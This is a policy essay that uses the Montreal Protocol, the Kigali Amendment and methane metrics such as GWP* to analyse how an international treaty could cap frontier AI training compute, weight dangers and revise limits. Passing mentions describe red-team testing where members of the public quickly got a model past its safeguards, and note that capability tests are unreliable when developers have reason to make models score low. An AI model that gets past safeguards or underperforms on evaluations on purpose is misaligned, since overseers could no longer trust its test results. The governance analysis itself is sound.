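By 2016 the limit for CFCs and halons was already zero in nearly every country, apart from a few exempted uses, so a new unit would have made no difference to it. HCFCs were still being phased out, and a new unit would have reopened schedules that countries had settled years earlier. A combined limit would also have let countries trade one kind of damage for another. If that limit were weighted by GWP, a country that gave up one tonne of HFC-125 could have used 4.8 tonnes of HCFC-141b instead, which would have harmed the ozone layer with no benefit to the climate. Separate limits prevent this, much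 as the separate groups for CFCs and halons did in 1987.

### Seven years of negotiation

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed limits on HFCs in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a joint proposal in 2010. The parties then spent several years discussing whether to form a group to consider the idea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016). The Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, ten years after the first proposal, and most developing countries faced no limit until 2024.

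*Growing Apart* (Yang, 2023) reports that until 2013 the major developing countries argued that the Protocol had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases. The objection was reasonable, since the treaty was about ozone. The Ozone Secretariat bases the legal answer on the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, which obliges countries to protect people and the environment from harm, including changes in climate that affect the ozone layer.

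Cost also mattered. No single chemical can replace HFCs in every use. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which warm the climate far less, work in existing designs with little modification, but companies hold many patents on them. Propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide are cheap but require bigger changes to equipment. China accepted HFC limits after talks with the United States in 2013, while India held out until a new government took office in 2014. Yang attributes much of the difference to where each country's manufacturers sold their products, since Chinese manufacturers exported to countries that were likely to restrict HFCs anyway, while Indian manufacturers sold mainly at home.

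India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states secured the later timetable. Some substitutes work less well in very hot weather, and these countries wanted time for better ones to appear. Delegates still hadn't settled the list of gases and their GWPs when they met in the early hours of the final night to read the text. Most then withdrew or postponed their remaining objections so that the agreement could go through.

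### Results after ten years

The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. Without the amendment, annual emissions would have nearly tripled, from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The Secretariat expects the agreed cuts to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions in total by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

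One year of decline is weak evidence for a trend that has to last decades. In developing countries the decline began in 2023, before their limits applied. It also began just after the three years that help set their baselines, when they had a reason to keep consumption high. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, is more critical than the Secretariat. EIA (2026) calculates that 82% of the national plans for reducing HFCs so far allow consumption to grow until at least 2029, which is legal for a country that starts below its baseline. EIA (2025) found that 14 of 122 countries had reported consumption above their baselines, though some of those figures may date from the year before the freeze.

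HFOs, the next substitutes, are not in Annex F and have no ODP in the treaty, so they add nothing to either total. A July draft of the Ozone Secretariat's note reports growing concern that some alternatives to HFCs may fall under new restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals, many of which persist in the environment. Neither of the treaty's units measures that harm, but in fire protection, concern about it has delayed the alternatives and contributed to renewed reliance on halons, which has made it harder to end ozone depletion.

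### An AI substitute that scores zero

Nobody seems to have applied the Kigali example to AI. The closest comparison is the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), whose lessons are more about incentives, reporting and funding than the choice of unit.

Kigali shows that a treaty can add a second unit without giving up the first. Governments that began with a limit on training compute could later add one on chips, or on the compute companies use to run models. They would not need to convert between the two units, because each would have its own total.

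But the parties in Kigali had considerable advantages. Although they needed a new amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, they already had a secretariat, expert panels, a reporting system and a fund to help developing countries. That fund has approved $174.5 million for HFC plans in 91 countries, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for all its work from 2027 to 2029. Substitutes were also available for many uses of HFCs. Refrigerator makers can replace HFC-134a with isobutane, which works well, but an AI developer that gives up a powerful model has no equally useful replacement that everyone agrees is safe.

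The negotiators could also take their time, because HFC consumption growing at 10–15% a year increases only two- to threefold in seven years. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI cites, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of seven years of talks would achieve what took about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start.

The AI equivalent of an HFC would do the same job as the thing a treaty counts, add nothing or very little to the total, and become more attractive because of the limit. Each of the proposed counts has at least one candidate:

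| What the treaty counts | Uncounted substitute | Could a second unit cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More computation each time a model answers | Yes, with a limit on compute for running models |
| Training compute | Better methods and training data | Hardly, since they have no natural quantity |
| Chips, by arithmetic speed | Chips with slow arithmetic but fast memory | Yes, with a weight for memory speed |
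| Scores on a capability index | Skills that no benchmark tests | Only after somebody develops a test |

Extra computation at the time of answering is the closest match. The MIRI draft does not count it as training, so developers who had reached the training limit would have a strong reason to use their chips for it. Kigali's remedy would work reasonably well because inspectors could measure this computation in FLOP or chip-hours, although ordinary use would make up most of the total.

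Better training methods are much harder to count than HFCs. An HFC has a chemical formula and a GWP, and somebody can weigh it at the factory. A better training method may be an idea in a published paper, which governments can't list in an annex and cut by 10% a year. MIRI would restrict the research instead, which would ban conduct rather than add a second quantity to count.

HFCs also left the treaty's original purpose intact. The ozone layer remained on course to recover while governments argued about them, because the harm they did was to warm the climate. An uncounted AI substitute would probably bring back the danger that the limit was meant to prevent. If that danger is a single catastrophic model, a seven-year negotiation over a second unit could easily end too late.

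## What greenhouse-gas weights show about agreeing on AI weights

The negotiators in Kigali borrowed their 100-year GWPs from climate policy, where the choice of 100 years was already controversial. Scientists broadly agree on how strongly each greenhouse gas traps heat and how long it stays in the air. The disputes are about how to turn those facts into a single weight, and they are mostly over methane. Methane lasts about 12 years in the air, whereas much of today's carbon dioxide will still be there in a thousand years, so methane's weight depends heavily on how many years the comparison covers.

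### One herd on three scales

Suppose that a herd of about 1,000 dairy cows gives off 100 tonnes of methane a year. The 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, contains several weights for converting this into carbon dioxide:

| Metric | What it compares with carbon dioxide | Weight | Herd's yearly total (tonnes of CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP over 20 years | Heat trapped over 20 years | 79.7 | 7,970 |
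| GWP over 100 years | Heat trapped over 100 years | 27.0 | 2,700 |
| Global temperature change potential (GTP), 100 years | Extra warmth in the hundredth year | 4.7 | 470 |

Methane from gas fields has slightly higher weights (82.5, 29.8 and 7.5) because its carbon came from underground and eventually becomes carbon dioxide.

The largest total is 17 times the smallest. The 100-year GWP is uncertain by about 40% either way, but switching from 100 years to 20 triples it. More research could narrow the uncertainty in each row of the table, but it wouldn't settle which row a government should use. That choice can change which gas the government should cut. If it can afford to prevent either one tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it should prevent the methane if it uses the 20-year weight and the carbon dioxide if it uses the 100-year weight.

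A 20-year horizon favours those who emit mainly carbon dioxide and counts against livestock farmers and gas companies. Campaigners for fast methane cuts often cite short-term figures. Greenpeace's *NZ's controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026), for example, says that methane traps 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide in the short term. New York State adopted the 20-year GWP in its 2019 climate law. The main objection, made in Climate Analytics' *Greenhouse gas accounting metrics under the Paris Agreement*, is that emphasising the short term would lead to higher carbon dioxide emissions and more warming later.

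GTP favours countries with large herds, and Brazil has argued for it. It compares temperatures in a single year, so it leaves out nearly all the warming methane causes in the decades before. Its value for methane is also less certain (4.7, plus or minus 2.9). The IPCC explains that metrics closer to the final damage are more relevant to policy but less certain, because each further step requires another model.

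The IPCC recommends none of these metrics, because the right one depends on its purpose.

### A weight that depends on past emissions

All three metrics share a weakness, which is that they don't distinguish a steady source of methane from a new one. If a herd of cows stays the same size, its old methane breaks down about as fast as the cows add more, so after a few decades the warming it causes grows only slowly. By contrast, a power station that emits carbon dioxide at a steady rate keeps adding to the amount in the air. According to the IPCC, the 100-year GWP overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over the first 20 years.

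Allen, Shine and colleagues (2018), in *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*, therefore proposed GWP* (pronounced "GWP star"), which depends mostly on whether emissions are rising or falling. The IPCC gives a later version of the formula:

CO₂-equivalent under GWP* = 100-year GWP × [0.28 × emissions now + 4.24 × (emissions now − emissions 20 years ago)]

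Cain, Shine and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’*, illustrate the idea with three sources that emit the same amount today but have different histories. For three herds, the IPCC's formula gives:

| Herd | Methane 20 years ago (tonnes) | Methane now (tonnes) | Total by 100-year GWP | Total by GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
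| Steady | 100 | 100 | 2,700 | 760 |
| New | 0 | 100 | 2,700 | 12,200 |
| Halved | 200 | 100 | 2,700 | −10,700 |

The negative total means that halving the herd lowers the temperature about as much as removing that much carbon dioxide from the air each year. GWP* describes temperature better than the alternatives do, and few of its critics deny this.

They object to its use for individual countries. Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, calculated methane emissions per person in 2015 both ways, in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent:

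| Country | 100-year GWP | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Under GWP*, Australia goes from four times China's level to below zero, although it still emitted far more methane per person than China. Rogelj and Schleussner call this "grandfathering", since countries that have long emitted a great deal can in effect continue, while a poorer country that expands its herds is held fully responsible for the increase. Countries could also earn credits by cutting from a high level. If New Zealand halved its methane between 2015 and 2035, its credits would offset about two and a half years of its carbon dioxide emissions. Rogelj and Schleussner would therefore use GWP* only for the world as a whole. They also calculated versions that compare each country with an equal share per person instead of its own past,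 and some of these put New Zealand above 40 tonnes.

Cain and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop GWP*, replied that a metric describes the effect of emissions and does not determine who should cut them. Governments could use GWP* to calculate how much warming each country has caused and then hold the rich ones responsible. They added that nobody asks countries to undo the warming from their past carbon dioxide, so anyone who demands this for methane should say why. Rogelj and Schleussner (2021) published a rebuttal.

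Cain and colleagues are right that the formula alone is not unfair. But once a treaty sets limits in that unit, a country's past emissions affect how much it may emit, even if no one intended this. Allen and colleagues had cautioned that a steady, high flow of methane can score zero under their original version of the formula and still be an important cause of the warming so far.

### How governments settled on 100 years

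The Paris Agreement of 2015 didn't name a metric, but its detailed rules of 2018 require countries to use 100-year GWPs when they report total emissions. UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a history by the secretariat of the UN climate convention, traces the 100-year horizon back to the convention's first reporting decisions in the 1990s and to the Kyoto Protocol. In 2011 the convention's scientific advisory body acknowledged that GWPs were not designed for a particular policy goal and had limitations for short-lived gases. It has discussed alternatives since 2009 but has repeatedly postponed the matter, most recently until 2027.

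Governments have kept the time horizon but updated the weights. Methane counted as 21 under the Kyoto Protocol and now counts as 28. The UNFCCC's 2022 decision *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* required all parties to the convention to use the current values by the end of 2024 and to consider an update by 2028. It leaves out the higher value for fossil methane, so a tonne of methane from a gas well counts the same as a tonne from a cow. Countries may report another metric only in addition to the required one.

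### New Zealand's methane target

Agriculture produces nearly half of New Zealand's greenhouse gases, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Methane target lowered, taxes ruled out*. The country avoids using a common weight at home by setting one target for methane from farms and waste, measured in tonnes of methane, and another for the long-lived gases. In October 2025 the government decided to weaken its 2050 methane target from a cut of 24–47% below 2017 levels to a cut of 14–24%, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government resets 2050 biogenic methane target*.

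The new range is based on a principle of "no additional warming", which means that New Zealand's methane should cause no more warming than it did in 2017. This principle turns the idea behind GWP* into a target. Meeting it still requires some cuts, because the climate adjusts slowly to past emissions. In Rogelj and Schleussner's climate model, the world's methane emissions must fall about 10% every 20 years to hold their warming constant. Over the 33 years from 2017 to 2050, that is a cut of about 16%, near the lower end of the government's range.

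The Spinoff reported that New Zealand's Climate Change Commission had advised a stronger target and found "no additional warming" inconsistent with the Paris Agreement. The Green Party called the change a "cheap accounting trick", while ACT, a party in the governing coalition, called it a win. By September 2026 another party, Opportunity, had promised to follow the commission's advice, according to Greenpeace's *Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction* (2026). Greenpeace also published commissioned research estimating that 10 billion tonnes of emissions would go uncounted this decade if the ten largest meat and dairy exporters adopted New Zealand's approach.

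With separate targets, New Zealand didn't have to settle how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of methane is worth, but it still had to argue over how much methane its farmers may emit. Its target also depends on other countries. Laura Revell, who served on the government's methane review panel, says in the Science Media Centre's *NZ’s new targets to manage its methane emissions* that if the rest of the world makes steep cuts, New Zealand will have to cut more to avoid additional warming. With less methane in the air, each remaining tonne traps more heat.

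### Choosing a harm and a horizon for AI

Governments that wanted to weight AI models by danger would face the same choices with much weaker evidence. They would have to choose a time horizon, and either pick one harm or find a way to add together cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control.

No published proposal seems to compare AI with methane, but some dangers from AI may fade as methane does. A model that is good at finding security flaws is most dangerous when it is new, before defenders have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. The danger from a model that helps people make biological weapons may last longer, as carbon dioxide does, because people can keep using a published model as long as copies exist.

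Model A, an invented example, is good at hacking and causes $10 billion of expected damage in its first year and half as much in each later year. Model B, also invented, creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would cost $20 trillion, so its expected damage is $2 billion a year, indefinitely.

| Expected damage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First year | $10 billion | $2 billion |
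| First two years | $15 billion | $4 billion |
| First 20 years | $20 billion | $40 billion |

Over two years model A is nearly four times as dangerous as model B, but over 20 years model B is twice as dangerous as model A. A government could defend using two years because AI changes too fast for anyone to predict damage further ahead, or 20 years because nobody can recall a published model. The two governments could accept every figure in the table and still rank the models differently.

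They could also disagree about how to add the harms. A government might count each dollar of pandemic damage five times, because society can recover from many separate hacks more easily than from one huge disaster. Model B would then score 20 over the first two years, against model A's 15. Permanent loss of control would be even harder to include. Any finite time horizon would leave out most of the damage, while an unlimited horizon would make this harm outweigh all the others, however small its probability.

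A country whose companies publish their models would prefer a short time horizon, while one whose companies keep theirs on their own servers, where they can withdraw them, would prefer a long one. A country that already runs many powerful models might also propose something like GWP*, arguing that the world has adapted to its existing systems and that only new ones add danger. This might be partly true for hacking. But although a steady flow of methane eventually stops adding much to the temperature, a steady yearly risk keeps adding to the chance of a catastrophe. If the existing systems create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance that one happens within 20 years is 18%.

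Governments could avoid adding different harms together by setting a separate limit for each. The IPCC mentions the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for such separate limits. But each CFC or halon belongs to only one of the Protocol's groups, while a general-purpose AI model may be good at both hacking and biology. Such a model would have to count in full towards each limit, and a developer could build it only if it fit within the strictest one.

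### What an imperfect metric can still do

Climate negotiators never agreed that 100 years was the right time horizon, yet countries have used it in their reports for about three decades. An AI treaty could likewise begin with a weight that everyone can calculate, even if few think it is ideal. The treaty would need a review date and a rule allowing countries to report other weights alongside it, as the climate convention has.

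Countries also report their emissions of each gas separately. Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020) note in *Demonstrating GWP* that anyone can calculate GWP* from figures governments already submit, as long as those figures keep short-lived and long-lived gases separate. Separate reporting would suit AI too. If governments reported training compute, chips and the results of each dangerous-capability test separately, a later conference could change the weights and recalculate the old totals. It could not correct those totals for a mistake in the weights if governments had reported only a combined score.

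However, a poor weight does less harm in reporting than in a binding limit. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target, so it loses little if the methane weight is wrong. The error is also fairly small and roughly known. The IPCC puts the ambiguity from using 100-year GWPs at up to 0.17°C in scenarios with an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C, which is about a fifth of the warming still to come in them. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI weight, and the security of a country that accepted a binding limit would depend on the error being small.

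## Keeping a limit in step with the harm

If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a fixed cap on training runs loosens threefold each year too, without anybody changing the treaty:

What the cap permits after t years, measured in the compute of the first year = cap × 3^t

After three years, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit a model as capable as one that once took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. To hold the permitted capability constant, governments would have to cut the cap to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

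The threefold rate, which Scher and colleagues use for the MIRI draft, is an older estimate from models released up to 2023. The 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found over about two and a half years is closer to fivefold a year. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁴ FLOP permits after three years | Cap that would hold capability constant | Time until that cap reaches 10²² FLOP |
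|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²¹ | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 2 years |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft requires no report for runs below 10²² FLOP. A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because an unmonitored cluster can reach it sooner. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, needs about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at half its maximum 16-bit speed, but only 54 days to reach 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

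Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They worry that a similar jump could come with little warning.

The ozone treaty never had this problem, because a kilogram of CFC-11 does not become more destructive each year. But scientists revised their estimates of the harm, governments decided that their first limits were too weak, and the treaty has procedures for handling both changes.

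### Panels, adjustments and amendments

Article 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to review their controls at least every four years, on the advice of expert panels. UNEP (2023) lists three panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. According to NOAA, hundreds of experts contribute to the scientific assessment, whose 2026 edition has co-chairs from NOAA, NASA and universities in Britain and Rwanda. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–7 July 2023* (2023) calls these assessments "non-negotiated", meaning that governments bargain only over how to respond to the findings.

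Once the panels have reported, the parties can make an "adjustment" under Article 2(9), changing the ODP of a listed substance, its GWP if it has one, or the size and timing of the cuts. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties must try for consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a change on the other.

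An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, and the whole process takes at least a year. A country that objects can still withdraw from the Protocol, but none ever has (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

Adding a substance to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment, for example, added HFCs. A government that joins the treaty agrees in advance to be bound if other countries tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, but not if they add new ones.

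Governments have used adjustments to make the treaty's limits much stricter. The 1987 text would have halved developed countries' production and consumption of CFCs by 1998, but the adjusted text bans nearly all of both from 1996. In 1995 the parties agreed that developed countries would give up methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010, and two years later they moved the date to 2005. The parties also moved the phase-out of HCFCs in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment and a few other uses.

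### Weights that hardly moved

The parties have rarely used this power to change a weight. In the clearest case, the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) lowered the ODP of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This made no difference to how much a country could use, because methyl bromide has a group to itself and its limits are percentages of each country's own past level (1991 for developed countries, the 1995–1998 average for developing ones). A developed country that used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 had a baseline of 700 ODP-tonnes under the old weight and 600 under the new one, so a 50% cut left it with 500 tonnes of the chemical either way.

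Scientific estimates moved much more. OzonAction sets the treaty's values beside those in successive scientific assessments:

| Substance | Treaty | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

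Stable weights probably helped. If the parties had followed every assessment, they would have cut methyl bromide's weight by more than a third in 1998 and then raised it in stages above its original value. Each change would have given producers a reason to lobby and made it harder to compare accounts from different years. Even a single revision can cause confusion for decades. The EPA's *Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a page last updated in 2024, still gives methyl bromide's treaty value as 0.7.

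However, some of the fixed weights were badly wrong. The EPA's table gives halon-1211 an ODP of 3 under the treaty and 7.9 in the 2010 assessment. The error did limited damage because developed countries had to stop producing and consuming new halons from 1994, with few exceptions, and the weight doesn't matter once the limit is zero.

An AI treaty could not count on the same luck, because most proposed caps would stay well above zero and an error would matter for as long as the treaty lasted. Halon-1211's weight was too low by a factor of 2.6. At the threefold rate, a fixed cap on training compute would be off by more than that within a year. The drift also goes in one direction, whereas the estimates for methyl bromide fell and then recovered.

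### Ways to keep an AI limit current

Proposals for AI differ in how quickly they respond, how much rivals have to agree on, and how open they are to capture, which happens when the people a rule restrains gain influence over those who set it. These ratings are rough judgements:

| Method | Speed | Consent of rivals | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expert revision | Days to more than a year | Needed for every lasting change | High |
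| Limits that fall on a schedule | Automatic | Needed once | Low after signing |
| Wide safety margin | Immediate, but wears off | Hard to get, since it bans useful models | Low after signing |
| Several quantities at once | No faster than the rules for each | Harder with each addition | Moderate |
| Expiry date | Slow | Easy at first, then needed again | High near the date |
| Restrictions on research | Slows the drift itself | Very hard to get | High |

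Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the cap, using broad tests of capability. The panel could lower the cap whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. If a score that had taken 10²⁴ FLOP now took 4 × 10²³, the cap might fall to 4 × 10²³. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to decide when to halt development, because tests can miss unknown dangers. Tests are more useful for adjusting a cap, since they only have to show that the same performance now takes less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want a substantial safety margin, because the tests are still imprecise. The panel would learn of each improvement only after somebody had used it, and only if it could test the model.

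The MIRI draft allows much faster changes than the ozone treaty. The director-general of its technical body can change the FLOP limits at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change. At the threefold rate, a cap loosens by only about 9% in 30 days, so this is fast enough.

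The veto is a bigger problem. A cap that nobody changes becomes looser every month, so a government that wants a looser cap can get one by vetoing each attempt to tighten it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent to help much, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

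Expert revision also depends on who the experts are. The ozone panels can recruit leaders from universities and government agencies, and anyone with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere. But the companies that an AI cap would restrain hold the best evidence on training efficiency. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work. A panel might not understand the latest methods without some of these people, but filling it with them would give it a strong interest in the result.

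A schedule would avoid a fresh dispute every year. The treaty could divide the cap by three each year unless the parties agreed otherwise, so that a government that refused to cooperate would get a tighter cap instead of a looser one. Nobody seems to have worked out such a schedule for training compute, though the ozone treaty's timetables are an obvious model. However, somebody would have to guess how fast training methods will improve. If they improved fivefold a year, the third year's cap of 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would permit training that had originally taken 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times what governments had intended. If they improved only twofold, it would permit training that had originally taken 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of what governments had intended. An annual expert review could correct the schedule, and the scheduled cut would take effect if the parties couldn't agree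 on a change.

A safety margin buys time, and how much time is easy to calculate:

Years until the margin is gone = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

A cap set ten times lower than governments think necessary loses that margin in about 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.4 years at fivefold. The margin created by the Protocol's rule of using the highest ODP in an uncertain range doesn't shrink this way, because the chemical's true effect stays about the same.

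Limiting several quantities helps when developers switch from one to another, but much less when training methods improve, because limits on FLOP and on chips would then both allow more capable models. A ceiling on measured capability would avoid this problem, and Finke suggests that a limit that captured the danger directly might never need relaxing. But no capability test is yet reliable when developers have a reason to score low.

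### When to relax a limit

Governments might also want to raise or end a limit once AI has become safer to develop. Finke calls the event that would permit this a relaxation condition, and looked for examples in a range of earlier agreements, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

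Finke judges possible conditions by whether they reflect the true level of risk, whether everyone can see that they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. The first criterion matters most. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it is unrelated to risk, and developers could spend the final months preparing for a rush. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI reflects the risk best, but nobody knows how to measure it reliably.

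One possible trigger for relaxing a limit is a test in which nobody can make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none got it to give harmful answers to all ten test requests. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have learned within a week that they had acted too early. Another possible trigger is a period without serious AI incidents, but a country that wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause some.

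Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The plan is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to research on ozone two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke would impose the limits first because AI develops much faster.

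The plan sensibly allows for how little anyone knows, but it doesn't prevent the limit from eroding. Finke acknowledges that AI would keep improving under a fixed compute limit. At the threefold annual rate, a cap would loosen 243-fold in five years, probably far more than any deliberate relaxation the new organisation would propose. The agreement also ends unless the parties extend it, so a government that wants it to end only has to refuse an extension.

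The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after conditions such as years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Finke would require only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. A longer notice period makes the limit more durable but gives a nervous government more reason not to sign.

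### Restricting research to slow the erosion

Scher and colleagues also try to keep constant how capable an AI a given amount of compute can produce. Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions include research on training models across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

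Inspectors can't measure ideas, so they would have to monitor people. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts haven't settled whether that rule is constitutional, because the government dropped the case that might have decided it. AI knowledge is also far more widespread than knowledge of bomb design was in 1946. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of the field.

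The ozone treaty didn't need to restrict research. Chemists' research produced substitutes for CFCs, which made the limits easier to accept. The restricted AI research lets developers build more capable AI with each permitted FLOP, so the treaty has to treat it as a threat. Rivals would find this hard to accept, since each would be letting the other question its best scientists. It would also give officials great power, because banning one method while only controlling another could decide which company or country stays ahead.

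Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research and concede that some progress would probably continue despite a ban. For instance, somebody might find a better way to prompt an old model, which requires no training. AI agents make the ban harder to police, because interviews with researchers reveal less when software does part of the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but companies have since given agents a growing share of the work.

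An imperfect ban could still help a good deal. If it slowed improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a cap would loosen by a factor of 1.7 over three years instead of 27, and reviewing the cap every three years might be enough.

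## Baselines: who keeps how much

A treaty with national totals has to divide the overall limit among countries. The Montreal Protocol divided it according to past use, limiting each developed country to a percentage of its own calculated level in 1986. A country that had used three times as much CFC as its neighbour could therefore go on using three times as much until both reached zero. Rogelj and Schleussner criticised this approach, known as grandfathering, in methane accounting. Developing countries have later schedules and other base years.

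It spared negotiators from deciding how much CFC each country deserved, but it penalised early action. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, McDonald (1989) pointed out that countries without such a ban could meet the first cuts more easily. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, consumed 259,250 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, including 136,248 tonnes in spray cans. By giving up CFC spray cans, the Europeans could cut their use of these two chemicals by 53%, slightly more than the 50% cut in CFCs that the 1987 text required by 1998. American firms had to start with refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, for which substitutes were harder to find.

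Article 2(6) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* let a few developed countries add the output of unfinished plants to their 1986 production. The plants had to be under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987, provided for in national legislation before 1987, and completed by 31 December 1990. The clause names no country, but negotiators wrote it for the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan for 1986–1990 included new CFC plants and ended on the day of the completion deadline.

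The extra production also could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person, or about 140,000 ODP-tonnes a year for some 280 million Soviet citizens. Developing countries could delay their cuts if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person. The treaty used population only to limit these exceptions, not to divide the total among countries.

### Allowances for the substitutes

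When the parties limited HCFCs, the first substitutes for CFCs, a plain percentage of past use would have been too strict, because countries needed more HCFCs in order to give up CFCs. The treaty therefore adds a small fraction of each developed country's past CFC use:

HCFC consumption baseline = 2.8% of CFC consumption in 1989 + HCFC consumption in 1989

A country that consumed 100,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in 1989 has a cap of 3,800 ODP-tonnes (2,800 + 1,000). If HCFC-22 is the only HCFC it uses, the cap allows about 69,000 tonnes of the chemical, up from the 18,000 it used in 1989. A second country with the same HCFC use but only 10,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs has a cap of 1,280. The difference is reasonable because the first country had more equipment to convert, but its heavier use of CFCs let it use about three times as much of the substitute. The production baseline is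 the average of this consumption baseline and the same sum calculated from production figures. The consumption cap fell to 65% of the baseline in 2004, 25% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and, apart from a small allowance mainly for servicing old equipment, zero in 2020.

The HFC formula adds part of the HCFC baseline in turn:

HFC consumption baseline = average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 + 15% of the HCFC baseline, all in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent

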